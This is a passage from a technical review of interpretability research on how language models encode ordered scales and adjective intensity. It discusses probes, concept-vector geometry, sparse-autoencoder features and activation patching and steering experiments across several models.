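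Singh also fitted a linear probe to the ranks in each domain and compared the probes' directions. At every layer, the cosines between domains were between -0.2 and 0.2, and Singh concludes that each domain has its own axis. However, cosines in this range can still be much larger than chance would produce. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses 1,536 numbers per activation, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.026, and even 0.1 is nearly four times that. The directions are also rough estimates, since each comes from only about ten items. In the middle layers, the digit probe predicted left-out digits worse than guessing the average rank did. Its direction there can hardly represent order, so its cosine with another domain's direction has little meaning.

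### The same arrangement in different directions

Two scales can have the same shape without sharing any direction. For example, three temperatures could lie at the corners of a right-angled triangle, while three words for water form an identical triangle in a plane at right angles to the first. Every cosine between a step in one triangle and a step in the other would be zero, but the cosines within each triangle would match. If two steps among the temperatures had a cosine of 0.7, so would the corresponding steps among the words. Psychologists call this match between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism, and the items themselves don't have to resemble each other.

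Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for such similarity in gemma-2-2b-it, a decoder with about two billion parameters. They used 72 pairs of short texts to compute a concept vector for each of 18 water words and for every whole degree from −20 to 110 °C. The water-word texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words. They then gave each water word an approximate temperature. One series was icy (1), cold (8), cool (15), room-temperature (21), warm (35), hot (55) and boiling water (100). Two others used nouns such as "ice", "snow", "rain" and "steam".

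The researchers paired every step from a colder word to a warmer one in the same series with the matching step between numbers, so "icy water" to "boiling water" went with 1 °C to 100 °C. This gave 49 steps on each side. They computed the cosine distance between every two steps on the same side, which gave 1,176 distances on each side, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. They never needed a cosine between a word and a number. They used only ranks because cosines can be a poor guide to long distances, as Modell and colleagues showed for points on a curve.

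Steps that start or end at the same word resemble each other automatically, so a positive correlation alone does not establish a match. If three vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to one another, the steps from the first to each of the other two have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the words mean. To measure how much agreement this overlap produces by itself, Cowley and colleagues ran a permutation test in which they randomly reassigned the words to temperatures 5,000 times, rebuilding the steps and recomputing the correlation each time.

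| Layer 10 of gemma-2-2b-it | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between water steps and number steps | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average agreement after shuffling | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Agreement that 5% of shuffles exceeded | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average cosine between matching steps | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Average cosine among number steps | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Average cosine among water steps | 0.16 | 0.16 |

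The agreement was well above the shuffled results at all nine layers that Cowley and colleagues tested, and at the equivalent layers of two models with 32 billion parameters. In the first four sets of activations from the small model, the agreement was already 0.56–0.62 even though cosines between matching steps were approximately zero, so the agreement there does not depend on a shared direction for warmth.

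The low cosines within each domain also suggest that neither domain has a dominant direction for warmth. Cowley and colleagues think the scales probably curve. That fits the invented four-word example, where one component ranks the words perfectly even though the average cosine over all pairs of steps is 0.28. The steps do have something in common, since overlap between unrelated vectors would produce an average cosine of only about 0.04 among the water steps.

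Cowley and colleagues conclude that the model arranges the two domains alike so that it can compare them through a simple mapping. A simpler explanation is that any two ordered scales would agree to some extent. If similarity falls with distance along each scale, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, both scales will have similar shapes whether or not the model relates them. Shuffling destroys the order of the words, so it cannot show whether the agreement comes from a link between water and temperature or only from each scale being ordered. A better control would test whether agreement falls when the water words are compared with an unrelated scale, such as prices or ages.

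The texts for numerical temperatures follow templates such as "The reading comes to 35°C" and differ only in the number, so their vectors may partly reflect which digits two temperatures share. Most of these vectors also had little effect when the researchers used them to try to make the model mention the temperature. Noise in the vectors would lower the cosines between matching steps, so 0.07 may understate how similar the directions are in the two domains.

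Work on numbers has found a similar combination of shared structure and separate directions. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that a model represents numbers in different subspaces for different tasks, but that a linear map can largely turn one task's representations into another's. Because representations can share a geometry without sharing directions, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) treats shared directions and shared geometry in different coordinates as separate hypotheses.

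Cowley and colleagues also looked for shared features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none of their 20 strongest features in common. The number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets averaged 0.016 for matched pairs and 0.012 for unmatched pairs. A pair with one of 20 features in common would score 1/39, or 0.026. Most of the shared features were broad. For example, "ice", "hail" and "snow" each shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with their temperatures. A search for common features would therefore have missed the similarity in arrangement.

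### Importance as size

Temperatures in digits are a long way from "good" and "excellent". A second test by Cowley and colleagues is closer, because it compares two sets of adjectives in order of degree. English speakers often describe importance in terms of size, as in "a big decision". The researchers paired nine size words with nine importance words:

| Size | Importance |
|---|---|
| microscopic | trivial |
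| tiny | negligible |
| small | minor |
| medium-sized | middling |
| sizable | noteworthy |
| large | significant |
| huge | important |
| enormous | crucial |
| colossal | momentous |

The researchers used each size word only in its literal sense. The 36 steps among size words agreed with the matching importance steps more than shuffled pairings did, at all four layers tested in each of the three models. The result for the small model held after they dropped the 20% of pairs whose vectors worked worst for steering.

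Here the directions agreed as well. The average cosine between matching steps was between 0.18 and 0.25, depending on the layer, while only 5% of shuffled pairings exceeded 0.09–0.12. This comparison by Cowley and colleagues is the most direct evidence of a shared component between two adjective scales in a decoder, although they describe corresponding steps across their metaphors as pointing in almost unrelated directions.

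However, the shared component may reflect word rarity or writing style instead of intensity. "Colossal" and "momentous" are both rarer than "small" and "minor", and the model that wrote the texts may have used more dramatic prose for both. It showed a similar tendency at first, describing both sizable and colossal things as "massive", so the researchers had to tell it which words were neighbours on the scale. Size and importance are also an unrepresentative pair of scales, because people already use size words for importance. Cosines between less related scales, such as size and taste, would be better evidence of a direction that covers every scale.

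### Brackets, tables and large numbers

Some ordered properties have many more degrees than a set of adjectives, and researchers can label them without relying on opinion. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, where a cell lies in a table, and the size of a number rounded down to a power of ten. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each property, they trained probes on the activations and ran principal component analysis on the average activation for each value.

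| Property | Values | Components needed for 90% of variance | Best test score in each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Power of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | *R*² of 0.54–0.69 |

*R*² is the share of variance that a probe explains in new examples. Bassi and Tomar conclude that brackets and table columns form one-dimensional curves because the tokens themselves indicate the value, while other properties require the model to combine information from several positions or interpret meaning. They consider this conclusion tentative because it is based on four tasks.

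The evidence that bracket depths form a curve is weaker than the table suggests. The probe was right on at least 99% of the training examples but only 53–57% of the test examples, so it had largely memorised particular tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 also pointed in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart. One outlier can produce a strong first component even when the other points have no order. For example, if ten of eleven averages are identical and the eleventh differs, the first component accounts for all the variance. Singh's digits had the same problem with 0, and a scale of adjectives might have it with a neutral word such as "okay".

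For powers of ten, the first component accounted for only 40–62% of the variance, and a plot showed no clear progression. The probes explained over 93% of the variance in the training data but much less in the test data. For Gemma-2-9B, the best test *R*² was 0.55, at layer 0. In deeper layers, the probe overfitted so badly that *R*² fell as low as −2.92, far worse than always predicting the average.

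This result may differ from Cacioli's orderly logarithmic spacing because the texts were very different. Cacioli put each number in the same few sentences, while Bassi and Tomar took numbers from web pages, where "1990" is usually a year and "1,990" may be a price. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found the same contrast with linear probes in Mistral-7B, where *R*² was above 0.998 for numbers in templates but 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers. Very large numbers are also rare in ordinary text, so their averages are noisier, and noise adds components. The test therefore shows only that averaging over varied text does not reveal an orderly scale of magnitude, and a model may still have one. Studies that average adjectives over varied reviews could have the same problem.

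Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders on the two Gemma models. For each feature they plotted a tuning curve, the feature's average activation at each value on the scale. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its curve almost always rose or almost always fell. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 leading features were selective at one layer. At another layer, one feature responded sharply to depth 0, a second rose steadily with depth, and a third peaked at the greatest depth. For powers of ten, up to 12 of the 20 were selective, but none was monotonic at any layer, and the curves were erratic.

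Whether a feature can meet the threshold for selectivity depends on how many values the scale has. A feature that is active at only one of eleven depths has a peak eleven times its mean. On a half-scale of three words, such as "good", "great" and "excellent", a feature that is active for only one word has a peak exactly three times its mean, so no feature could count as selective. Under this definition, the three words would show no tiling even if each had its own feature.

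In a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced the part of each activation that lies along the first three components with the same part from a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the accuracy of the indentation probe from 93% to 43%, while swapping three random directions had practically no effect. Information about indentation is thus concentrated in a few directions, but the test does not show that the model uses it, because the researchers measured the probe's answers rather than the model's.

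### Curves mixed with other information

Averaging isolates a scale only if everything else cancels. Otherwise the result contains both the scale and whatever varies along with it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a method that works on individual activations instead of averages. Superposition here means that a model represents several properties by adding their vectors together, so that

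activation = *φ*(*z*) + *η*,

where *z* is the value of the property, *φ*(*z*) is the corresponding point on its curve and *η* is everything else.

Modell's probe searches for any smooth function of *z* that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict, whereas an ordinary regression probe predicts only *z* itself. It finds the best such function, then the next best one unrelated to the first, and so on. For each function, it estimates the direction in which the activation moves as the function rises. Together, the functions and directions trace the curve. The probe should find only *z* if the scale lies on a straight line, but if the scale has an arch, it should also find a function that is high in the middle and low at the ends.

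Modell tried this on Llama 2-7b with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, half for training and half for testing. The most predictable function was almost exactly the year of release, but several others were predictable too. Modell combined the first five into new functions that were easier to interpret, and these roughly separated the decades, with *R*² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new titles. A single curve can therefore have a separate readout for each part of a scale, which might be mistaken for tiling. Adding points from the curve to the model's activations also shifted the release years it gave.

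The method suits years much better than adjectives. It needs a numerical value for every example, and Modell estimates that current large models may require tens of thousands of examples, unless the number of dimensions is reduced first. It also assumes that *z* is independent of everything else in the text. That is doubtful even for songs, since genres change over time. Strong adjectives also differ systematically from mild ones in frequency and style. Star ratings for reviews come closer to providing enough examples with numerical values, but people write differently about products they love, so the independence assumption would still fail.

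### How one vector can rank scales with different directions

In BERT, a single difference vector computed from merit words ranked the words on unrelated scales better than chance. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) cites that work as evidence that gradable properties are linearly encoded. But Singh found that the directions of different domains were nearly at right angles, as did Cowley and colleagues in their study of temperature. Both findings can be correct, because ranking better than chance requires only that the steps towards stronger words point slightly in the same direction.

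Suppose each scale's step from mild to strong has length 1 and consists of a small part *c* along a direction *g* that all scales share, plus a remainder unrelated to any other scale:

step = *c* × *g* + √(1 − *c*²) × remainder.

Two such steps have an average cosine of *c*². The temperature test's value of 0.07 gives *c* = 0.26, so the shared part makes up only 7% of each step's squared length. A difference vector from one scale will correctly rank a pair on another scale whenever its cosine with the pair's step is positive.

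How often a vector ranks pairs correctly depends on how widely the cosines scatter around their average. Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304 numbers per activation, and random directions in that many dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. If the cosines scattered that much around an average of 0.07, nearly every pair would come out in the right order, because the average would be more than three standard deviations above zero. The best vector for BERT-base ranked about 87% of the untied pairs in CROWD correctly. With random scatter in 768 dimensions, an average cosine of only about 0.04 would produce that result.

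Averaging over many scales strengthens the shared part, because the remainders partly cancel. If a difference vector averages *N* scales, its cosine with a step on a new scale is on average

*c*² / √(*c*² + (1 − *c*²)/*N*).

With *c*² = 0.07, this is 0.07 for one scale and 0.24 for eighty, about as many as CROWD or DEMELO contains. Two scales could therefore appear almost unrelated to each other even if an average over many scales worked well on both.

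However, these calculations assume that the remainders spread evenly over every dimension, and real activations do not. The concept vectors for different water words had an average cosine of 0.71 at layer 10 of Gemma. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the main component of Gemma's word embeddings, on the features it measured, runs from bad to good. If the steps between words also concentrate in relatively few directions, as they may, random steps would have larger positive and negative cosines.

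A standard way to express this is the effective number of dimensions,

*D* = (Σ *λ*)² / Σ *λ*²,

where each *λ* is the variance along one principal component. If all the variances are equal, *D* is the full number of dimensions, and if a few are much larger than the rest, *D* can be very small. Random cosines have a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*D*. The table shows how this affects ranking, assuming that the cosines scatter normally around their average. The values of *D* below 2,304 are illustrations, not measurements.

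| Effective dimensions | Standard deviation of random cosines | Pairs ranked correctly, average cosine 0.07 | Pairs ranked correctly, average cosine 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 69% | 96% |

In an uneven space, then, a cosine of 0.07 could easily be accidental, and a vector from one scale would rank words on other scales much less reliably, though a vector averaged over many scales could still do well. A cosine between two scales should therefore be compared with the spread of cosines in the same layer of the same model, not with the figure for random directions in an even space. One could measure that spread with steps between equally intense words, such as "huge" and "enormous", or between words that differ in frequency but not in degree.

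The shared part could reflect rarity or style as well as intensity, as with the difference vector in BERT. Nobody has checked this for the steps in Gemma or Qwen.

The figures also come from different models and materials. The rankings are from BERT and its relatives, while the low cosines are from decoders and mostly involve digits, months or numerical temperatures. No published study appears to have measured both rankings and cosines for the same adjectives in the same model. A researcher could do this with the half-scales in DEMELO by calculating the cosines between all the mild-to-strong steps, checking whether they exceed those for steps between equally intense words, and testing whether scales with higher cosines also rank each other better. If they do, the partial overlap in direction would explain the rankings, but a common direction could not be the reason if scales with near-zero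 cosines ranked each other just as well.

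## Whether sparse features grade a scale or divide it

Researchers must choose the words that belong to a scale before they can compute a difference vector or a set of principal components. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from millions of ordinary activations, without such a list. Researchers then check whether any of the features respond to degree.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

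*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. With shorter names for the matrices, they are

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*,

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* contains one number for each feature, its strength on that token, and there are many more features than entries in *x*. Each feature has a row in *E*, which works like a linear probe, and a column in *D*, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

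Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero. One common method adds a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the strengths. Another, TopK, keeps the *k* highest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero.

A sparse dictionary could encode degree with a single feature that activates more strongly the higher a word is on the scale, so more for "excellent" than for "good". It could instead tile the scale with several features, each of which activates most strongly over one part of the scale and less on either side.

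Suppose good = (1, 1), great = (1, 2) and excellent = (1, 3), where the first number represents approval and the second intensity. These invented words lie on a straight line, yet a dictionary of either kind can rebuild them exactly:

| Dictionary | Feature direction | good | great | excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | approval (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded | intensity (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
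| Tiled | mild (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiled | middling (0.45, 0.89) | 0 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Tiled | strong (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The strengths for "great" add up to 3 in the graded dictionary and 2.24 in the tiled one, and the tiled dictionary also has the lower total for the other two words. It uses one feature per word instead of two. Sparsity pressure therefore favours tiling if the dictionary has room for the extra feature, even though the model in this example stores intensity along a straight line.

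Whether an autoencoder can learn the tiled version depends on its encoder. Along a straight line, a linear reading for "great" is the average of the readings for "good" and "excellent", so it can't be positive for "great" alone. A ReLU encoder therefore can't produce a feature that peaks in the middle of a straight line, and such a peak from a ReLU encoder is evidence that the scale bends or that something else in the activations changes with degree. A TopK autoencoder can produce one because it keeps only the *k* largest readings. If each feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto that feature's direction, the readings for "great" are 2.12, 2.24 and 2.21, so with *k* = 1 only the middling feature remains active.

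The penalty can also make a graded feature look like a detector of strong praise. If an activation contains an amount *a* of a feature's direction, the strength *z* that minimises (*a* − *z*)² + *λz* is *a* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 1, amounts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for three increasingly positive words become strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. The feature is then inactive for the mildest word, although the model represents a degree of praise for all three.

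### When a small group of features is enough

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues ask when an autoencoder can represent a whole curve with a few features. They treat an activation as a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. An autoencoder captures a curve if one fixed group *S* of features rebuilds every point *x* on it to within a chosen error *ε*:

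|*x* − Σ *f*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)| ≤ *ε*,

where the sum runs over the features in *S* and *d*(*i*) is the direction of feature *i*. The group may contain no more features than the number of dimensions the curve spans. An arch needs two, for example, even though a single number gives the position along it.

They prove that capture follows if three conditions hold for a curve that spans *k* dimensions. The dictionary must contain *k* features whose directions span exactly those dimensions, the reconstruction error must be low, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine below 1/(2*k* − 1) in absolute value. That limit is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.09 for six. The last condition is strict, since even a dictionary of 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the smaller ones that Bhalla and colleagues trained, would probably include a few pairs above 0.09.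 The mild and middling directions in the invented example have a cosine of 0.95, which is above both limits.

When an autoencoder has more features available than the curve has dimensions, it may use different ones for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of this tiling, which they call shattering and dilution:

| Regime | Features for the curve | Active at any one degree | Active together |
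|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as its dimensions | The same group throughout | All of them |
| Shattering | Many more | One or very few | Hardly any |
| Dilution | Many more | A group that changes gradually along the curve | Those that cover the same stretch |

An artificial test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spirals and line segments, produced all three regimes. Each example combined four of the shapes, and the TopK autoencoders trained on these examples could use between 3 and 25 features at a time (*k*). Too few features shattered the shapes and too many diluted them. The reported capture peaked near *k* = 4, which is surprising because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them should need about ten features. Another measure, how cleanly the features fell into one group per shape, was best when *k* was between 8 and 16.

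### Temperature and other concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder from Meta. They used sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" for 150 temperatures, and similar sentences for 99 ages. Other concepts included dates, colours, sentence length, political bias and the formality of 1,000 sentences. They recorded the activation of the last token at layer 19 and trained five types of autoencoder on activations from that layer.

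None of the autoencoders captured the concepts compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions each concept spanned, so Bhalla and colleagues place current autoencoders in the dilution regime. ReLU may account for some of the extra features. The theorem assumes an ideal encoder that can use negative amounts of a feature, but ReLU prevents negative amounts, so a circle around the origin needs at least three features even though it spans two dimensions. The main result is an average over concepts and autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether formality or temperature behaved differently from the rest.

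Individual features typically covered part of a concept and overlapped with other features. Among the features for calendar years, some indicated the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active again every ten years. The last-digit features track how a year is written rather than how late it is. Features for adjectives could similarly track spelling or word endings rather than degree.

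The features also varied between autoencoders, though the arrangement of a concept's values was nearly the same in each. This suggests that much of the tiling comes from the dictionary, as in the invented example, and that the arrangement comes from the model. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of features. They found such groups by modelling which features tend to be active together, and recovered temperature and political bias without labels. They also found a concept they had not looked for, the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

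To test whether the model uses these arrangements, they divided each scale into five to ten ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and traced a path in small straight steps from one average to the next. They took a prompt with a value near the middle of the scale and, at each step, shifted its layer-19 activation by the matching amount. The temperature prompt ended with ", which is", and they tracked the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning" as the next word. The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

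Position on a scale of numbers affected which graded adjective the model favoured. This result is more useful than the smoothness of the change, because a small change in an activation normally produces a small change in the output. The adjectives appeared only as outputs, so the experiment does not show how the model represents "freezing" when it reads the word. The experiment also used averages of the model's activations, not sparse features, and it did not test whether the bend in the path matters by comparing it with a straight path from the coldest average to the hottest.

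### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clearer case of tiling in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model prose with lines wrapped at a fixed width. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits.

Ten sparse features each covered only part of the range of character counts. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two were active at once, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose encoder also works like a linear probe followed by a threshold. Such a feature's activation cannot rise and then fall along a straight line, so the rise and fall of these features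 is evidence that the model's representation of the count bends. The model's average activations for the 150 counts did form a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to account for 95% of the variance, even though a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.985. The ten features together reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

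The model also used the curve. Removing those six dimensions at an early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also changed whether the model broke the line in a prompt with 42 characters on its last line by replacing the average activation for that count with the average for other counts.

They give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. With 150 equally spaced counts along one dimension from the origin, the last would be 150 times as far out as the first, and normalisation would squeeze the high counts together. The model must also detect when the count is just short of the line width. Some attention heads do this by rotating the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In one dimension, a linear step can only stretch or shift positions, so it cannot produce this match.

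Adjective scales, like counts, have an order and two ends, and a model may need to compare positions on them. However, a half-scale often has only three or four words, so a model is under much less pressure to keep neighbouring degrees apart. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curves for the next word's length and the number of characters remaining bent only moderately over a range of 1 to 15. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a simpler shape is enough for the smaller range. By the same reasoning, a scale from "good" to "awesome" might hardly need to bend.

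Tiling is also easier to recognise for character counts than for degrees of merit, because the same word can appear 10 or 60 characters into a line. A feature that is active only around 60 is therefore not just detecting a word, whereas a feature that is active only for "excellent" may be. To show that it represents a high degree of merit, researchers would need to find that it also activates for "superb" and for strong praise without a scalar adjective, but not for "good".

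Other models show part of this pattern. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used text wrapped at 150 characters and found features with hill-shaped curves in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features in each model spanned almost the whole line. GPT-2's features were less orderly, and models in the GPT-2 family predicted at most 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 77.9% for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so it did not establish that the open models use these features. Features also do not tile every ordered property, since Bassi and Tomar found erratic curves for numeric magnitude.

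### Features with labels about intensity

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features, lists two features in GPT-2 small whose labels seem to describe adjective intensity. Feature 9007 at layer 8 has the automatic label "adjectives related to a high level of intensity or comparison", and feature 7555 at layer 9 has the label "adjectives related to levels or degrees of something".

The tokens these features make more likely suggest other explanations. The ten tokens that feature 9007 promotes most all contain a closing quotation mark, alone or with other punctuation. The feature may respond to words inside quotation marks, some of which are strong adjectives. A second automatic label on the same page describes "specific high-frequency adjectives and noun phrases" and does not mention intensity.

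Feature 7555 most strongly promotes "sophistication", "abstraction" and "maturity", according to Neuronpedia. These nouns would fit after "a high level of", so the feature may respond to phrases that introduce a degree. Such a feature would carry information about degree without ranking "good" below "excellent".

Automatic labels cannot show whether a feature grades a scale or divides it. A language model usually writes them from the tokens the feature promotes and from sample texts, especially those where the feature is strongest. A feature that grades merit and a feature for "excellent" alone could have the same strongest examples. They respond differently to "good" and "great", but those words may not appear in the samples. T-Tech found that even plausible labels often missed what counting features tracked, and that the tuning curves were needed to see it.

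Samples at lower strengths help only if researchers know what strength measures. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) discusses a feature for the word "grow" that, according to its label, is strongest when "grow" refers literally to an increase in size and weaker for related words such as "rise" and "expand". Its strength seems to depend on how close a word is to a typical use of "grow", not on how much something grows. A merit feature could likewise be strongest for "good" because "good" is the most typical word of praise. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that researchers do not yet understand well what a feature's strength measures, and its proposed method ignores strength by default.

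### Whether features are units of meaning

Grindrod argues against the view that words are combinations of basic features, on which "good" and "excellent" might contain the same merit feature in different amounts. He says features can rebuild an activation without being parts of a meaning, just as strips cut from printed words can rebuild the words without being parts of what they mean. Features sampled at random also look too specific to be building blocks, and include ones for salt, air conditioning and aviation regulations. Larger dictionaries make this worse because sparsity favors narrow features. A small dictionary might describe a blue square with one feature for blue and one for square, while a larger one might have a single feature for blue squares.

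Grindrod also doubts that it makes sense to vary the amount of some features, and asks what it would mean to halve the "royal" part of "king". This objection is weaker for scalar adjectives, because half as much merit is a lower degree of merit.

Grindrod prefers to treat features as units like words, connected in a network by similarity of meaning. Such a network needs separate, countable units, but activation space is continuous, so there are always more directions between any two features. Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing, since nobody expects a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. In a footnote, he allows that some meanings do look continuous, such as how tall something must be to count as "tall" in a given context. That threshold is a separate matter from how "tall" and "towering" are ordered, but intensity raises the same difficulty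 because there are meaningful degrees between "good" and "excellent".

A finite set of features can represent a continuous scale if their strengths vary. Ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent 150 character counts this way, with mixtures of neighbouring features for the counts in between. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned features covering very similar ranges, so the division was not arbitrary. They did find some splitting, where several features covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly at different line widths. Features in Llama varied more between autoencoders, which also suggests that this stability may be unusual. If so, a group of features would be a better candidate for a unit of meaning than any single one.

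No published study appears to have measured the tuning curves of sparse features on adjective half-scales. Researchers could do so with the sentences that Garí Soler and Apidianaki used for BERT, though for a decoder the context must come before the adjective. They could choose features on some sentences and plot their curves on others, using ReLU autoencoders of several sizes. The test should include words of equal strength, such as "excellent" and "superb". A graded feature should rise from "good" to "excellent" and be about equally strong for "excellent" and "superb". A feature that covers only the strong end of the scale should respond to "excellent" and "superb" but not to milder words such as "good". A feature that only detects the word "excellent" would not respond to "superb".

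## Changing activations to test whether degree is used

Projections, curves and sparse features can show that degree is recoverable from a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation while the model is running and compare the output with the output of an unchanged run. They can remove a component of the activation (ablation), replace it with the matching component from another input (patching), or add a vector (steering).

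### How the interventions work

Let *x* be an activation and *d* a direction of length 1, so that *x* · *d* is the activation's position along *d*. The three interventions are

ablation: *x* − (*x* · *d*) *d*

patching: *x* − (*x* · *d*) *d* + (*x*′ · *d*) *d*

steering: *x* + *c* × *v*,

where *x*′ is the activation from another input, *v* is the steering vector and *c* is its coefficient. Many researchers ablate by setting the position to its average over many texts, since zero may be an unusual value.

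In the earlier example, "good" was (2, 1), "excellent" was (5, 1), and the direction was (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The table shows how each intervention changes "good" when the steering vector is this direction.

| Intervention on "good" | New activation | Position along *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching from "excellent" | (3.08, 2.44) | 3.8 |
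| Steering with a coefficient of 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 |
| Steering with a coefficient of 4 | (4.4, 4.2) | 6.0 |

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information along a direction. If performance drops, the model needs that information for at least the task tested. If performance doesn't change, the model may still be using a copy of the information elsewhere. Patching tests whether changing the position along the direction is enough to make the model treat one input like another, and it uses only positions the model itself produced. Steering can move an activation any distance along the direction, so researchers can plot the output against the coefficient, but it can also push the activation beyond anything that real text produces. In the example, a coefficient of 4 moves "good" well past "excellent". Any large change can disrupt a model, so each method needs a comparison with equally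 large changes in random directions.

### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied all three methods to sentiment in two families of decoders, GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a favourable or unfavourable adjective and a matching verb, and recorded the adjective's activation. They then computed a sentiment direction in five ways. Four used only the activations and, in some cases, their labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's predictions as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

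The directions were tested by patching each one between texts of opposite sentiment in Pythia-1.4b and counting how often the model's prediction reversed. The tests used new adjectives in the template and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Method of finding the direction | Template reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
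| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Favourable average minus unfavourable average | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Difference between two automatically found clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The ablation test used Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The revised version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), repeated the test on whole film reviews, and accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

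Commas held much of this information, though they have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points, nearly half the full effect. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points, so most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern in short stories about one person who loves parties and another who hates them. They patched in activations from stories with the preferences swapped, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct word, "excited" or "nervous", for one of the characters. Patching only the words before the punctuation reduced this measure by 38%, and patching only the punctuation reduced it by 37%. When they inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each person's preference, patching the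 punctuation had a 15% larger effect than patching the words. If models summarise degree at punctuation too, changing only the activation at "good" may leave a copy of its original degree at the next comma.

The direction also reflects context. In GPT-2 small, a word such as "doubt" starts on the negative side, but in "Don't doubt it" it moves to the positive side in later layers. With the clustering method, 96% of 27 negated examples changed sides between the first and tenth layers.

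### Whether the direction orders "good" and "excellent"

These tests cover the difference between positive and negative, but not the ranking of words by degree within either. The positive training adjectives include "adequate", "decent", "good", "excellent" and "superb", all with the same label.

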